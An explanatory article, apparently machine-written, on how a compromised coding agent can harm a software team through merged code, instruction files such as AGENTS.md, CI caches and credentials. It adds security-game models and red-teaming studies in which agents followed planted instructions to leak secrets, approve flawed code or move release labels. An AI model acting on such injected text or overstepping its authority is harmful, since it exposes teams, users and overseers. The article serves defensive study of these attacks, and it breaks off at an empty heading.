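# Shared exposure when some team members use compromised coding agents

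## How one developer's coding agent can affect the whole team

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and uses online tools on a developer's behalf. Examples include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. An agent works with the access of the developer who runs it, so an attacker who takes control of the agent gets at least part of that access too. Members of a software team share code, the systems for testing and releasing it, and often passwords and keys. A compromise of one developer's agent can therefore harm colleagues and the people who use the team's software. The systems and people that a compromise can affect are its reach, which security engineers informally call its "blast radius".

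Coding agents can affect more of a team's systems now that they can do more without approval. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into six levels, numbered from 0, by what the tool may do without asking. An autocomplete tool at level 0 can affect only the line the developer is writing. At level 3 the tool runs commands, so a fault can affect the developer's machine, the build server and any connected service. At level 4 a human checks only the finished result, and a fault can also affect shared infrastructure and live systems. The levels describe how a tool is used, so the same product can carry different risks within one team. It can be at level 2 for a developer who approves every change and at level 4 for a colleague who leaves it running unattended in the cloud.

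### From an issue to a release

Suppose Ana and Ben work on the same program. Its code and history are kept in a repository, a shared store on a service such as GitHub. A user has reported a bug by opening an issue, a note attached to the repository, and Ana asks her coding agent to fix the bug. Her request starts a session, which is one stretch of work by an agent under one developer's account and permissions.

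The agent first reads the issue, the relevant code and usually an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which agents load for guidance on the project. It can read all this through Ana's access, but Ana did not write all of it. If the repository is public, a stranger may have written the issue.

Next the agent edits the code and runs the tests, with permissions that depend on where it runs. On Ana's laptop, its commands run under her user account. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the project folder, but its maker, Anthropic, warns in its documentation that a command Ana approves can still write anywhere her account can. A cloud agent works on a temporary machine instead. GitHub's *Application card* says Copilot's cloud agent gets a fresh environment for each session, behind a firewall, and Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says it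 can open only the repository where it is working.

Ana's approval of individual commands is a weaker check than it sounds. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment, with less to lose than on their own projects, so real developers may do somewhat better. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

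When the tests pass, the agent pushes its work to a branch, a separate line of the code's history, and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before anyone merges it. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, only people with write access can start Copilot's cloud agent, and it can push only to branches set aside for it. Agents that use a developer's own access also inherit that developer's exemptions. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, GitHub applies the repository's branch rules to the access that Ana has connected, and Anthropic notes that a rule this access can bypass does not stop the session's push, so if Ana is allowed to skip review on the main branch, her agent is too.

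The pull request can also trigger the CI pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and often releases code when a repository changes. The pipeline has its own token for the repository and access to whatever secrets the team has stored for it. By default, GitHub treats Copilot's cloud agent like an outside contributor, so the pipeline waits until a person reviews the change and approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators skip this approval, because waiting for it slows the work down. GitHub warns that the setting may allow unreviewed code from the agent to gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

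Ben then reviews the pull request and merges it, using his own permissions. If the repository requires approvals, someone other than Ana must approve the pull request, because GitHub does not count her approval when she asked Copilot to write it. This safeguard has no effect in repositories that don't require approvals. Finally, the pipeline publishes the new version with the project's publishing credential, a key or token that Ana and Ben may never have handled.

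Four sets of permissions are now involved: Ana's, the pipeline's, Ben's and the publishing credential's. A compromised agent starts with only Ana's. How much further it gets depends on what other people and systems accept from her session without checking.

### Three kinds of compromised agent

A compromised agent is one that serves an attacker, and it can come to do so in three quite different ways.

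An attacker may manipulate the agent with text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) gives an example that involves GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An attacker could file an issue containing such text in a public repository. An agent that read the issue could then look up information in its user's private repositories and copy it into a pull request that the attacker can see. The attacker would not need to break into any system or supply fake software.

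An attacker may also tamper with the agent's software, or with an extension it loads, and wait for developers to install it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a program's users through the code, tools or services used to make it. In February 2026, for example, someone published an unauthorized release of the coding agent Cline. Such attacks predate coding agents; in 2020, Russian hackers put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds' network-management software, affecting about 18,000 organizations.

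In the remaining case, an intruder who has already broken into a developer's account or computer uses the agent there. The agent receives the intruder's instructions through the normal channel, in its user's name. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 similarly hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools.

A defense against one kind of compromise can be useless against another. Filters that look for hostile instructions in web pages and issues may stop some manipulation. They don't protect against a tampered agent, whose built-in safeguards the attacker may have removed, and they are unlikely to catch an intruder who types ordinary requests. To guard against tampering, a team needs to control which versions it installs, and the vendor needs to protect its publishing credentials. The useful measures against intruders are the familiar ones of protecting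 accounts and devices and revoking stolen credentials quickly. Least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs, helps in all three cases because it limits what the attacker gains.

One attack can also begin as one kind of compromise and lead to another. If a manipulated agent gives away the credential used to publish a second agent, everyone who installs the second agent's next release gets tampered software. Calling the whole attack "prompt injection" in a headline leaves out the step at which most of the victims could have been protected. Jha and colleagues define compromised agents even more broadly, including those that make unreliable decisions with no attacker present. Such mistakes can do just as much damage, but nobody is choosing the target or adapting to the defenses.

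### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The first kind uses prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the analogy between the two attacks is misleading in one respect. Programmers can send commands and data to a database engine separately, and the engine will then never run the data as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives the developer's request, the project's files and the stranger's issue as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which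 it breaks text, and only predicts the next token. Marking some passages as data, or training the model to give them less weight, can make it less likely to follow instructions in them, but neither creates a boundary that the machine enforces.

David C therefore suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix ordinary software once somebody finds the confusion, but David C expects that a model may never be completely fixable, and advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. One rule that follows, which the post credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. For example, an agent that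 reads a stranger's issue should be able to do no more than the stranger could.

Filtering is harder in code repositories. Jha and colleagues point out that documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the commands for installing a program, and that an agent that ignored them all would be of little use. A filter therefore has to judge whether an instruction belongs there, which is harder than detecting one.

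Recent models resist injection much better. Anthropic commissioned a test from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode, where a second model checks actions before they happen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. In a comparable mode of Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are strong results, but the test covered only 72 distinct scenarios. Even with no successes, the true share of scenarios that would work against the Claude models could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. The testers also tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, while a determined attacker would tune them against the current one.

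Responding that August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking tired humans, but he wanted independent confirmation and doubted that any such check could catch a malicious software package whose setup steps look routine. Later that month, according to Willison (2026), the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way past auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, although it relied more on hidden code than on hidden instructions. It seems that injection has become much harder against the best-defended agents, but that a team still can't plan as if it were impossible.

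### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

According to Willison's 2025 essay, an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Coding agents often have all three from the start. They can read the team's code and credentials, they take in untrusted content from issues, packages and web pages, and they can send data out through almost any network request or a public pull request. An agent with only two of the three is much safer, so Willison advises removing one. The ability to send information out is usually the easiest to remove.

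The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an agent can do a team plenty of harm without stealing anything. An agent with no way to send data out can still write a bad change into the shared code. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces, which confines an agent to approved internet domains and stops it from changing files outside the project folder. This protects the keys elsewhere on Ana's laptop. But the project folder has to stay writable for the agent to do its job, and that folder holds the code that Ben is about to merge.

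### Four routes to colleagues

Merged code is the most obvious route. Once a change is in the main branch, everyone who updates their copy and runs the program or its tests also runs the agent's code, on their own machine and with their own permissions. If the pipeline releases the change, customers run it too. If the team reviews pull requests, reviewers have a chance to catch a harmful change before it reaches these people.

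Instruction and configuration files spread the same way but affect agents differently. A change to AGENTS.md may look like a note on house style, but colleagues' agents will load it at the start of their next sessions and use it as guidance throughout. Configuration files can also add tools. Claude Code, for example, reads a project's list of MCP servers from a file that teams can keep in the repository, so one merged edit can offer a new server to every colleague's agent. Each user must approve these servers before Claude Code connects to them, except in some kinds of session.

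Some companies also give their agents a shared search index built from internal documents and code, which creates a less visible version of the same route. A legitimate user adds material to the index, and it shapes the answers that other users get, though they may never see the material itself. Jha and colleagues call this danger shared-state contamination. They cite an experiment in which planting five texts per question in a collection of millions was enough to control the answers. Most such experiments used general text, so it is less certain how well the method works on code.

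The CI pipeline is a third route. To save time, pipelines keep caches of downloaded components for later runs to reuse. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that runs on the same branch share a cache, whatever job they do, and that each run restores the contents as it finds them. A low-privilege job that could write to the main branch's cache could therefore plant code that a high-privilege job with access to the release secrets would later run. Until June 2026, outsiders could sometimes do this by triggering a badly written job, for instance by commenting on an issue. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced a fix that lets jobs triggerable by outsiders read the main branch's cache but not write to it.

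That fix keeps out strangers but does much less about a team member's compromised agent, because a job that starts when a collaborator pushes to the main branch can still write to the cache. Secrets are exposed too. GitHub has warned that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets stored in it, though a team can hold some back until a reviewer approves their use. Ana's agent works under her account, so it has the same access to the cache and secrets as she does.

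Credentials are the fourth route, and the damage depends heavily on which kind a team uses. The token that GitHub creates for each pipeline job works only in that job's repository and expires when the job ends. An older type, the classic personal access token, gives access to every repository its owner can reach in their organizations, as well as their personal repositories. GitHub tells teams in *Compromised runners* never to put one in a pipeline, and it recommends keys or service accounts with the fewest permissions needed. A developer's laptop may hold several broad credentials left over from other work, and an agent running there may be able to read them. Hosted agents can avoid some of this exposure. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works, which gets a short-lived substitute valid only for that session. For other agents,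 Willison suggests allowing access only to credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen one is worth little.

### Why a colleague without an agent is still exposed

Suppose Ben distrusts coding agents and has never installed one. The instruction-file route can't affect him because he has no agent sessions. The other three routes still can, because none of them requires him to use an agent. When he updates his copy of the program and runs the tests, code from Ana's session runs under his account, where his keys are stored. The pipeline that releases his work also uses the same cache and secrets as hers.

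Ben's exposure can even be larger than Ana's. If he stored a classic token as a secret in their shared repository for an automated job, everyone with write access to that repository can use it. A compromised agent on Ana's laptop could take the token and open other company projects that Ana has no permission to see.

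## What theory says about security that depends on colleagues

Ben's safety depends partly on precautions that only Ana can take. Economists call this interdependent security. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) introduced it in *Interdependent Security* with the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it usually has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. A bomb that a careless airline lets through can destroy a careful airline's plane, so the careful airline gets less protection for the money it spends on screening.

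### Two colleagues deciding whether to protect

Suppose Ana and Ben both run coding agents. Each must decide whether to pay for a precaution, such as moving the agent to a machine that holds none of their other credentials. The precaution costs c. Without it, each has a probability p of a breach that starts in their own session and causes a loss L. The precaution removes that risk, but it doesn't protect against a breach passed on by a colleague. An unprotected colleague passes one on with probability q, and it causes the same loss. Each person can suffer the loss at most once.

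If Ben protects himself, Ana faces only her own risk. She pays c with the precaution and loses pL on average without it, so she is better off taking it if c is below pL.

If Ben doesn't take the precaution, Ana's expected cost with it is c + qL, because his breach can still reach her. Without it, her expected cost is pL + (1 − p)qL, where the factor 1 − p reflects that she can lose L only once. The precaution lowers her expected cost when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L. This limit is lower than before because, with probability q, Ana would lose L through Ben even if she took the precaution.

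If p = 0.1, q = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 9, the two limits are 10 and 8, and the cost lies between them.

| Ana's expected cost | Ben protects | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana protects | 9 | 29 |
| Ana does not | 10 | 28 |

Ana should protect if Ben does and go without if he doesn't, and the same holds for Ben. "All protect" and "none protect" are therefore both stable, since neither person gains by changing course alone. But each loses 9 if both protect and 28 if neither does. They can remain unprotected simply because each expects the other not to protect, and a believable promise to protect would be enough to change that.

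If the precaution cost 12, a promise would not be enough, because each would do better without the precaution whatever the other did. Both would then face a cost of 28 instead of 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and getting out of it takes a subsidy, a penalty or a central rule.

People's costs can also differ. If the precaution costs Ana only 7, she takes it whatever Ben does, which makes it worth 9 to Ben. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a few people like Ana tip a whole group into taking the precaution.

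The trap gets worse as a network grows. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computers, one infected machine can harm all the others, and the lower limit becomes pL multiplied by 1 − q once for each unprotected colleague. With the numbers above, the limit falls from 8 for two people to 4.1 for five and 1.3 for ten.

### How easily the trap disappears

The bad outcome depends on the precaution being useless against harm that arrives from a colleague, but software precautions often stop some of that harm. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds a term for the share of passed-on attacks that get through a protected person's defenses. If that share is 90% instead of 100%, Ana's expected cost of protecting beside an unprotected Ben falls from 29 to 27, which is less than the 28 she faces without protection. A precaution that stops even a tenth of the incoming harm is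 therefore worth taking whatever Ben does. Ana might achieve this by also running the team's tests on the separate machine, because code from a colleague's session would no longer run on the same machine as her keys.

It also matters that the loss can occur only once. If losses added up, protection would save Ana the full pL whatever Ben did, and there would be no lower limit. Almost every model covered in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, by Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan, rules out additive losses. This is reasonable for a poisoned release that ruins the product's reputation, but two credential thefts usually do more damage than one.

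The example also has a high q. In their computer version, Kunreuther and Heal keep q no higher than p, since a machine must catch a virus before passing it on. A q above p makes sense only if a breach can pass through Ana's session and harm Ben without harming her, as a bad code change might. With q at 0.05, two colleagues would always find the precaution worth 9, though the trap would return in a team of four. The trap therefore seems more serious for large teams with much in common than for pairs.

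In a company, the employer bears most of the loss, while Ana has the inconvenience of taking the precaution. She may therefore have less reason to take it than she does in the model.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested a similar game on 95 students in groups of five or seven. Only about 3% of the early rounds ended with everyone protecting or no one protecting. Players reacted to bad luck instead, and those who had just suffered a loss without protection were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy it in the next round. Halving the price for everyone raised the share who protected by about 26 points. Shafran also tested the tipping idea by treating two members of each group as if they had free protection. This raised the share who protected among the rest by only about 6 points, and the effect was not statistically significant in every analysis. The players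 risked just 24 cents a round, but they saw the exact odds, which developers never do.

### The weakest link

In an older model, a group is only as safe as its least careful member. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. Nobody gains by contributing more than the least willing member, so everyone contributes only as much as that member is willing to give.

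Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to programmers and system administrators. The weakest link is the person who gains least from being careful relative to the effort it takes. When that effort varies between members, larger teams are less reliable because they are more likely to include someone who finds care very hard. When all members are identical, they choose the level of effort that is best for the group, whatever its size. The problem therefore comes from differences between members. The remedy is to make care easier for whoever finds it hardest, since urging everyone else to be more careful doesn't make the team more reliable.

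Some protection works the opposite way and depends only on the greatest effort anyone makes. In this case, which Varian calls "best shot", one person does all the work while the others free ride. A team has elements of both. Any of several agents with write access may let in a harmful change, but one careful reviewer may be enough to stop it.

Weakest-link groups can also get stuck below the level of effort their least willing member would accept, if each person expects little of the others. Varian shows that this problem disappears when people act in turn and see what the others have done. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007), groups often failed to coordinate when everyone decided at once, and did better when members could move in sequence. A team could easily copy this by making each person's agent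 settings visible to the rest.

Hirshleifer's formula does not include the number of links. Under it, a team of twenty agent users is as safe as an equally careful team of five, although each additional user gives an attacker another chance.

### Fewer users or narrower reach

Suppose that each agent user has a 2% chance per year of a compromise (an invented figure), independent of everyone else's. The chance that five users all escape is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one compromise is 9.6%. With twenty users, that chance is about 33%.

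Colleagues are harmed only if a compromise spreads beyond the session where it began. If 30% of compromises reach shared systems, each user exposes the team to a yearly risk of 0.6%. If only 5% do, the risk is 0.1%.

| Agent users | At least one compromise | One reaches shared systems (30% do) | One reaches shared systems (5% do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 11.3% | 2.0% |

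Twenty users with narrow reach therefore endanger their colleagues less than five with broad reach. This result depends on the numbers in the example, which cuts reach to a sixth but the number of users only to a quarter. But narrowing reach lets all twenty people keep their agents, though some tasks will take longer.

Counting users can also be misleading. If the five who keep their agents take on work for the other fifteen and run four times as many sessions as before, much of the apparent security gain may disappear.

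### When agents fail together

The calculation assumes that each user's risk of compromise is independent of the others'. That assumption fails if everyone relies on the same tool or plugin. Laszka and colleagues point out that a single flaw in a dominant product lets attackers strike many of its users at once.

Suppose the 2% is instead the yearly chance that someone exploits a plugin that all twenty users share. The chance of any compromise falls from 33% to 2%, but a compromise now affects all twenty sessions at once. If each session has its own 30% chance of reaching shared systems, at least one almost certainly will. Reducing each session's chance to 5% still leaves a 64% chance that at least one will. That reduction therefore lowers colleagues' yearly risk only from 2.0% to 1.3%, compared with a drop from 11.3% to 2.0% when compromises are independent. Against a shared flaw, a team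 gains more by controlling which plugins it installs and when it updates them than by limiting what each session can reach.

Using several different models may restore less independence than a team hopes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which code from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. A majority vote among five of the models gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent. These were ordinary coding mistakes, and models may differ more in how they respond to attacks.

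### Attackers who choose their targets

Kunreuther and Heal treat p and q as fixed, as if breaches were accidents, but an attacker can look for the easiest or most valuable target. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies their argument to AI agents in finance, assumes that the attacker can study a system's design before attacking it.

When Chan and colleagues made the attacker a player in the game, there was no longer a stable outcome in which each person definitely protects themselves or definitely doesn't. They assumed that only one attack happens at a time, that protection is worthwhile for a known target, and that unprotected targets are worth attacking. If Ana knew she was the target, she would protect herself, and the attacker would turn to someone else. In the stable outcomes that remain, players choose their actions with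 certain probabilities. In the version where protection cannot stop attacks passed on by others, people whose carelessness would do the most damage to others tend to protect themselves most often, out of self-interest, because they are the attacker's preferred targets.

Protection can also push attacks onto colleagues. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) shows that people may then spend more on protection than is best for the group. According to *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019), members overspend when attacks seldom pass between them and underspend when attacks pass easily. In densely connected networks, underspending begins at a lower rate of spread. A software team that shares code, a pipeline and secrets probably underspends.

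For the team example, the main consequence is that averages can hide much of the risk. Suppose one of the five users manages releases and has a 6% chance of compromise, with a 90% chance that a compromise reaches shared systems. For each of the other four, those chances are 1% and 15%. The averages are still 2% and 30%, but colleagues' yearly risk is 6%, twice the earlier figure. The release manager's session accounts for nearly all of that risk, so it is the first one to restrict.

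Reach also changes over time. A developer may hold a powerful credential for one afternoon, and an attacker can get further the longer a breach goes unnoticed. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, harm spreads only one step, but *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) models networks of AI agents in which a compromised agent can take over others by planting instructions in output they read. If such takeovers happened often, a fixed 30% would understate the danger.

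A team cannot look up its own values for these models, and Chan and colleagues note that deliberate attacks are so rare that their probability is very hard to estimate. But comparing precautions takes less information than forecasting incidents. If compromises are independent and the risks are small, the risk to colleagues is roughly the number of users times each user's chance of a compromise times the share of compromises that reach shared systems. Halving that share then reduces the risk about as much as halving the number of users, whether the yearly chance of a compromise is 2% or 0.2%.

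## Experiments on taking over agents through repositories and pipelines

The 2% yearly chance of compromise in the earlier example was invented, and experiments can't supply the true figure. Researchers choose the attack, the agent and its settings, so a success shows only that the attack is possible under those conditions. Experiments are more useful for finding out which material agents trust too readily and which precautions help.

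In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran an early large test on two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They took rule files, which are instruction files that developers share online, and added instructions to run harmful commands. Their test system, AIShellJack, contained 314 such attacks, covering 70 techniques from a public catalog of hackers' methods. The attacks succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the tool and model. The researchers used Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old models, and let the tools run commands without asking, as many developers do for convenience.

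### Live tests in GitHub pipelines

Many projects now run an agent inside the CI pipeline, where it reviews pull requests or sorts issues with no developer present. A stranger may be able to start the agent just by opening a pull request, and the agent works with the pipeline's token. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 pipeline files on GitHub that mentioned Anthropic's CI agent, 2,200 that mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 that mentioned Google's.

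Their software, also called GitInject, attacks these agents in real pipelines. For each run, it creates a temporary GitHub repository, sets up the agent, submits a pull request or issue containing the attack, and waits for the pipeline to finish. It then checks the outcome, such as whether a secret appeared in a public comment, and deletes the repository. For attacks meant to mislead a reviewing agent, a language model judged the resulting review and the researchers checked each verdict.

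The researchers ran the agents in their vendors' published configurations, except for Google's agent, which they set to give pull requests from outsiders access to the repository's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning.

The team tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs for each combination of attack, agent and model. Some attacks tried to steal credentials, and others tried to get a flawed change past the reviewing agent or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applied to every agent, so the team tested 23 pairings of attack and agent. In 15 of them, the attack succeeded with at least one model. Each vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated highly severe. For example, Cline's agent listed its owner's private repositories after reading an issue. The unauthorized Cline release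 in February resulted from the same general kind of weakness.

### Pull request text and instruction files

An attacker could put the harmful instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, or in an instruction file that the pull request added. The agents treated the two very differently, loading instruction files as guidance from the project's owners before they began the review. Because the pipeline fetched its files from the pull request, a stranger's instruction file could guide the review of their own change before anyone had merged it.

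| Model | Text attacks that succeeded | Instruction-file attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

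Six of the nine models resisted all the text attacks in the table, but only two resisted the instruction files. The table leaves out the billing attack, which used a very long pull request to make the agent do expensive work. That attack succeeded against all four vendors' agents and cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request in the case the researchers priced.

The wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. The researchers tried the same two attacks in instruction files and in pull request text on the seven models that obeyed instruction files. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the attack worked only in the instruction file. In the other four, it worked in both. The researchers also had a model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways each and tried these versions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty succeeded in an instruction file and failed in a pull request.

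One of those attacks manipulated the agent's judgment without stealing anything. A pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw. It also added an instruction file that excluded such flaws from the review. Claude called that part of the code sound and raised only minor points elsewhere. Without the instruction file, Claude found the flaw. A maintainer who relied on the team's own tool would have wrongly concluded that the module was sound.

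The results in the table are not enough to conclude that better models will solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the newest of their families in the test. The first two resisted both attacks in the table, but Gemini followed both instruction files, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. The researchers also reported the flaws to the vendors, who may have changed how their agents load these files.

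Isbarov and colleagues doubt that vendors can remove the weakness entirely, because an instruction file is useful only if the agent follows it. Vendors also keep adding new kinds of instruction files, including custom commands and tools, which the researchers did not test.

The weakness isn't specific to GitHub. The researchers moved two of the attacks on Claude Code to GitLab, a rival service, and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on both platforms when delivered through instruction files. When delivered through pull request text, they failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the attack to steal a token succeeded in all five runs and the attack to mislead the reviewer succeeded in one of five. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face did not separate pull request text from the owner's guidance, but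 they didn't confirm this.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 43% for an attack that failed in all five runs, and as low as 57% for one that succeeded in all five.

### Why simulated tests missed the attacks

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, in which the agent calls imitation tools that return prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues compared results from three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) with live results for the same 69 cases. Fourteen of the attacks worked in real pipelines. AgentDojo correctly predicted four of these successes and wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed. The other two simulators predicted that every attack would fail.

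Even so, InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results in 80% of cases, compared with 74% for AgentDojo. They scored well because most of the attacks did fail.

The errors came from missing details of the pipeline. In a real pipeline, the step that fetches the code may leave a token on disk, where an agent can find it. The simulators had no such token, so an agent that obeyed the attacker obtained nothing. They also lacked restrictions that block some attacks in real pipelines, such as limits on network access. Nobody designed these simulators to represent pipelines, and adding such details would make them more accurate. Until then, an agent's good score on a general benchmark is poor evidence that a team's own pipeline is safe.

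### What each defense stopped

The researchers then tested defenses against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defense would prevent.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Leave no repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
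| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes itself | 9 | 4 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 0 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one setting and didn't prevent any useful work, so the researchers recommend it for every project, whether or not it uses an agent. The setting doesn't protect other credentials, such as the key the agent uses to reach its model. Restricting the agent's tools blocked the credential thefts in the test, including the theft of a model key, but it also prevented a legitimate task that needed those tools.

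Neither measure helps when the attack targets the agent's judgment, because the attack succeeds if the agent merely overlooks something. Removing Markdown files, the format of CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, stopped the instruction-file attacks, but it also hid genuine documentation from the reviewer and would miss instructions in other formats.

Preventing the agent from merging changes did not stop any of the nine attacks. The agent could still recommend the flawed change to a person or reveal a credential.

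The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders, whose pull requests it excluded from automatic review. But it does not protect against an instruction file that someone has already merged.

Requiring a person to approve each run has a similar limit. The attack cannot start if the maintainer refuses, but once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as before. The researchers therefore left this option out of their comparison.

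### When the attack comes from a colleague's agent

GitInject's main tests did not include a compromised agent working for a trusted team member, so the following is partly inference. If Ana's agent is compromised, it opens pull requests under her account, and the author filter lets them through because she is on the trusted list. All nine attacks would again work against a team that relied on the filter alone, and two would work against a team that also used the other three measures.

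Some attacks would probably be easier through Ana's agent. In the test, stealing Google's model key required the riskier setting because GitHub normally withholds secrets from outsiders' pull requests. Ana has write access, so her agent can reach the repository's secrets without that setting.

A merged instruction file would be worse. If Ana's agent adds a harmful line to AGENTS.md and Ben merges it, the reviewing agent could then load that line whenever it reviews anyone's work, including Ben's. The filter checks who opened the current pull request, so it wouldn't catch the line. Removing Markdown files would still protect the agent in the pipeline, but developers who did the same in their own sessions would lose the file's guidance. AIShellJack is the closest test of those sessions because its harmful rule files were already part of the project, but its models are too old for its success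 rates to be a good guide.

There is also some direct evidence from an attack that Isbarov and colleagues tried and then dropped. The attack planted instructions in the error logs read by an agent that repairs failed builds. When they launched it from the repository owner's account, the agent moved a release label onto unreviewed code in all five runs, so users who relied on that label would have received that code. When they launched it from an outsider's account, the repair job never started. They excluded the attack because it requires push access to the repository, which a colleague's compromised agent would have.

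Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, studied this kind of danger more systematically. In their experiment, an attacker controls a component that one colleague maintains, such as an app's server. Another developer's agent has to use that component, and when a test fails, the error message includes a harmful instruction presented as part of the repair. The server's owner is entitled to report errors but has no authority over files or keys on other people's machines, yet the agents often acted as if the right to report errors included that authority.

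The test covered ten attacks, five models and versions of a to-do app in four programming languages. Against a simple research agent, 2,845 of 3,000 attempts (94.8%) succeeded. The attacks succeeded less often against commercial agents, in 61.3% of attempts on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Two of the ten attacks failed every time on both products, but rewording them raised their success rate to between 33% and 47%.

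With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same instruction succeeded in 2% of attempts when it appeared in a debugging document, 58% in a log and 98% in a live error message. In GitInject, the same model resisted instructions in pull request text but followed those in instruction files every time. How readily an agent follows an instruction seems to depend heavily on the role that the surrounding text plays in its work.

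Shared components also let one compromise affect many people. When ten developers' agents used the same compromised server, an average of 8.5 to 9.9 of them carried out an attack, depending on the model. In another demonstration, each agent planted the instruction in a new test file for the next agent to run, and this worked for all five steps the researchers tried.

Fu and colleagues found no easy way to prevent these attacks through the agent's instructions. With a general warning about unsafe error messages, attacks still succeeded in 95% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% on GPT-5.4 mini. A strict list of forbidden actions reduced this to 6% and 11%, but the agents then completed only 61% and 21% of comparable legitimate requests, because actions such as changing a file's permissions can be harmful or normal. The tests used a toy app and small or older models, so the results may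 not apply to a large company's systems. The authority problem would remain, though, since developers constantly need their agents to act on errors from other people's components.

### Disguised data and unexamined changes

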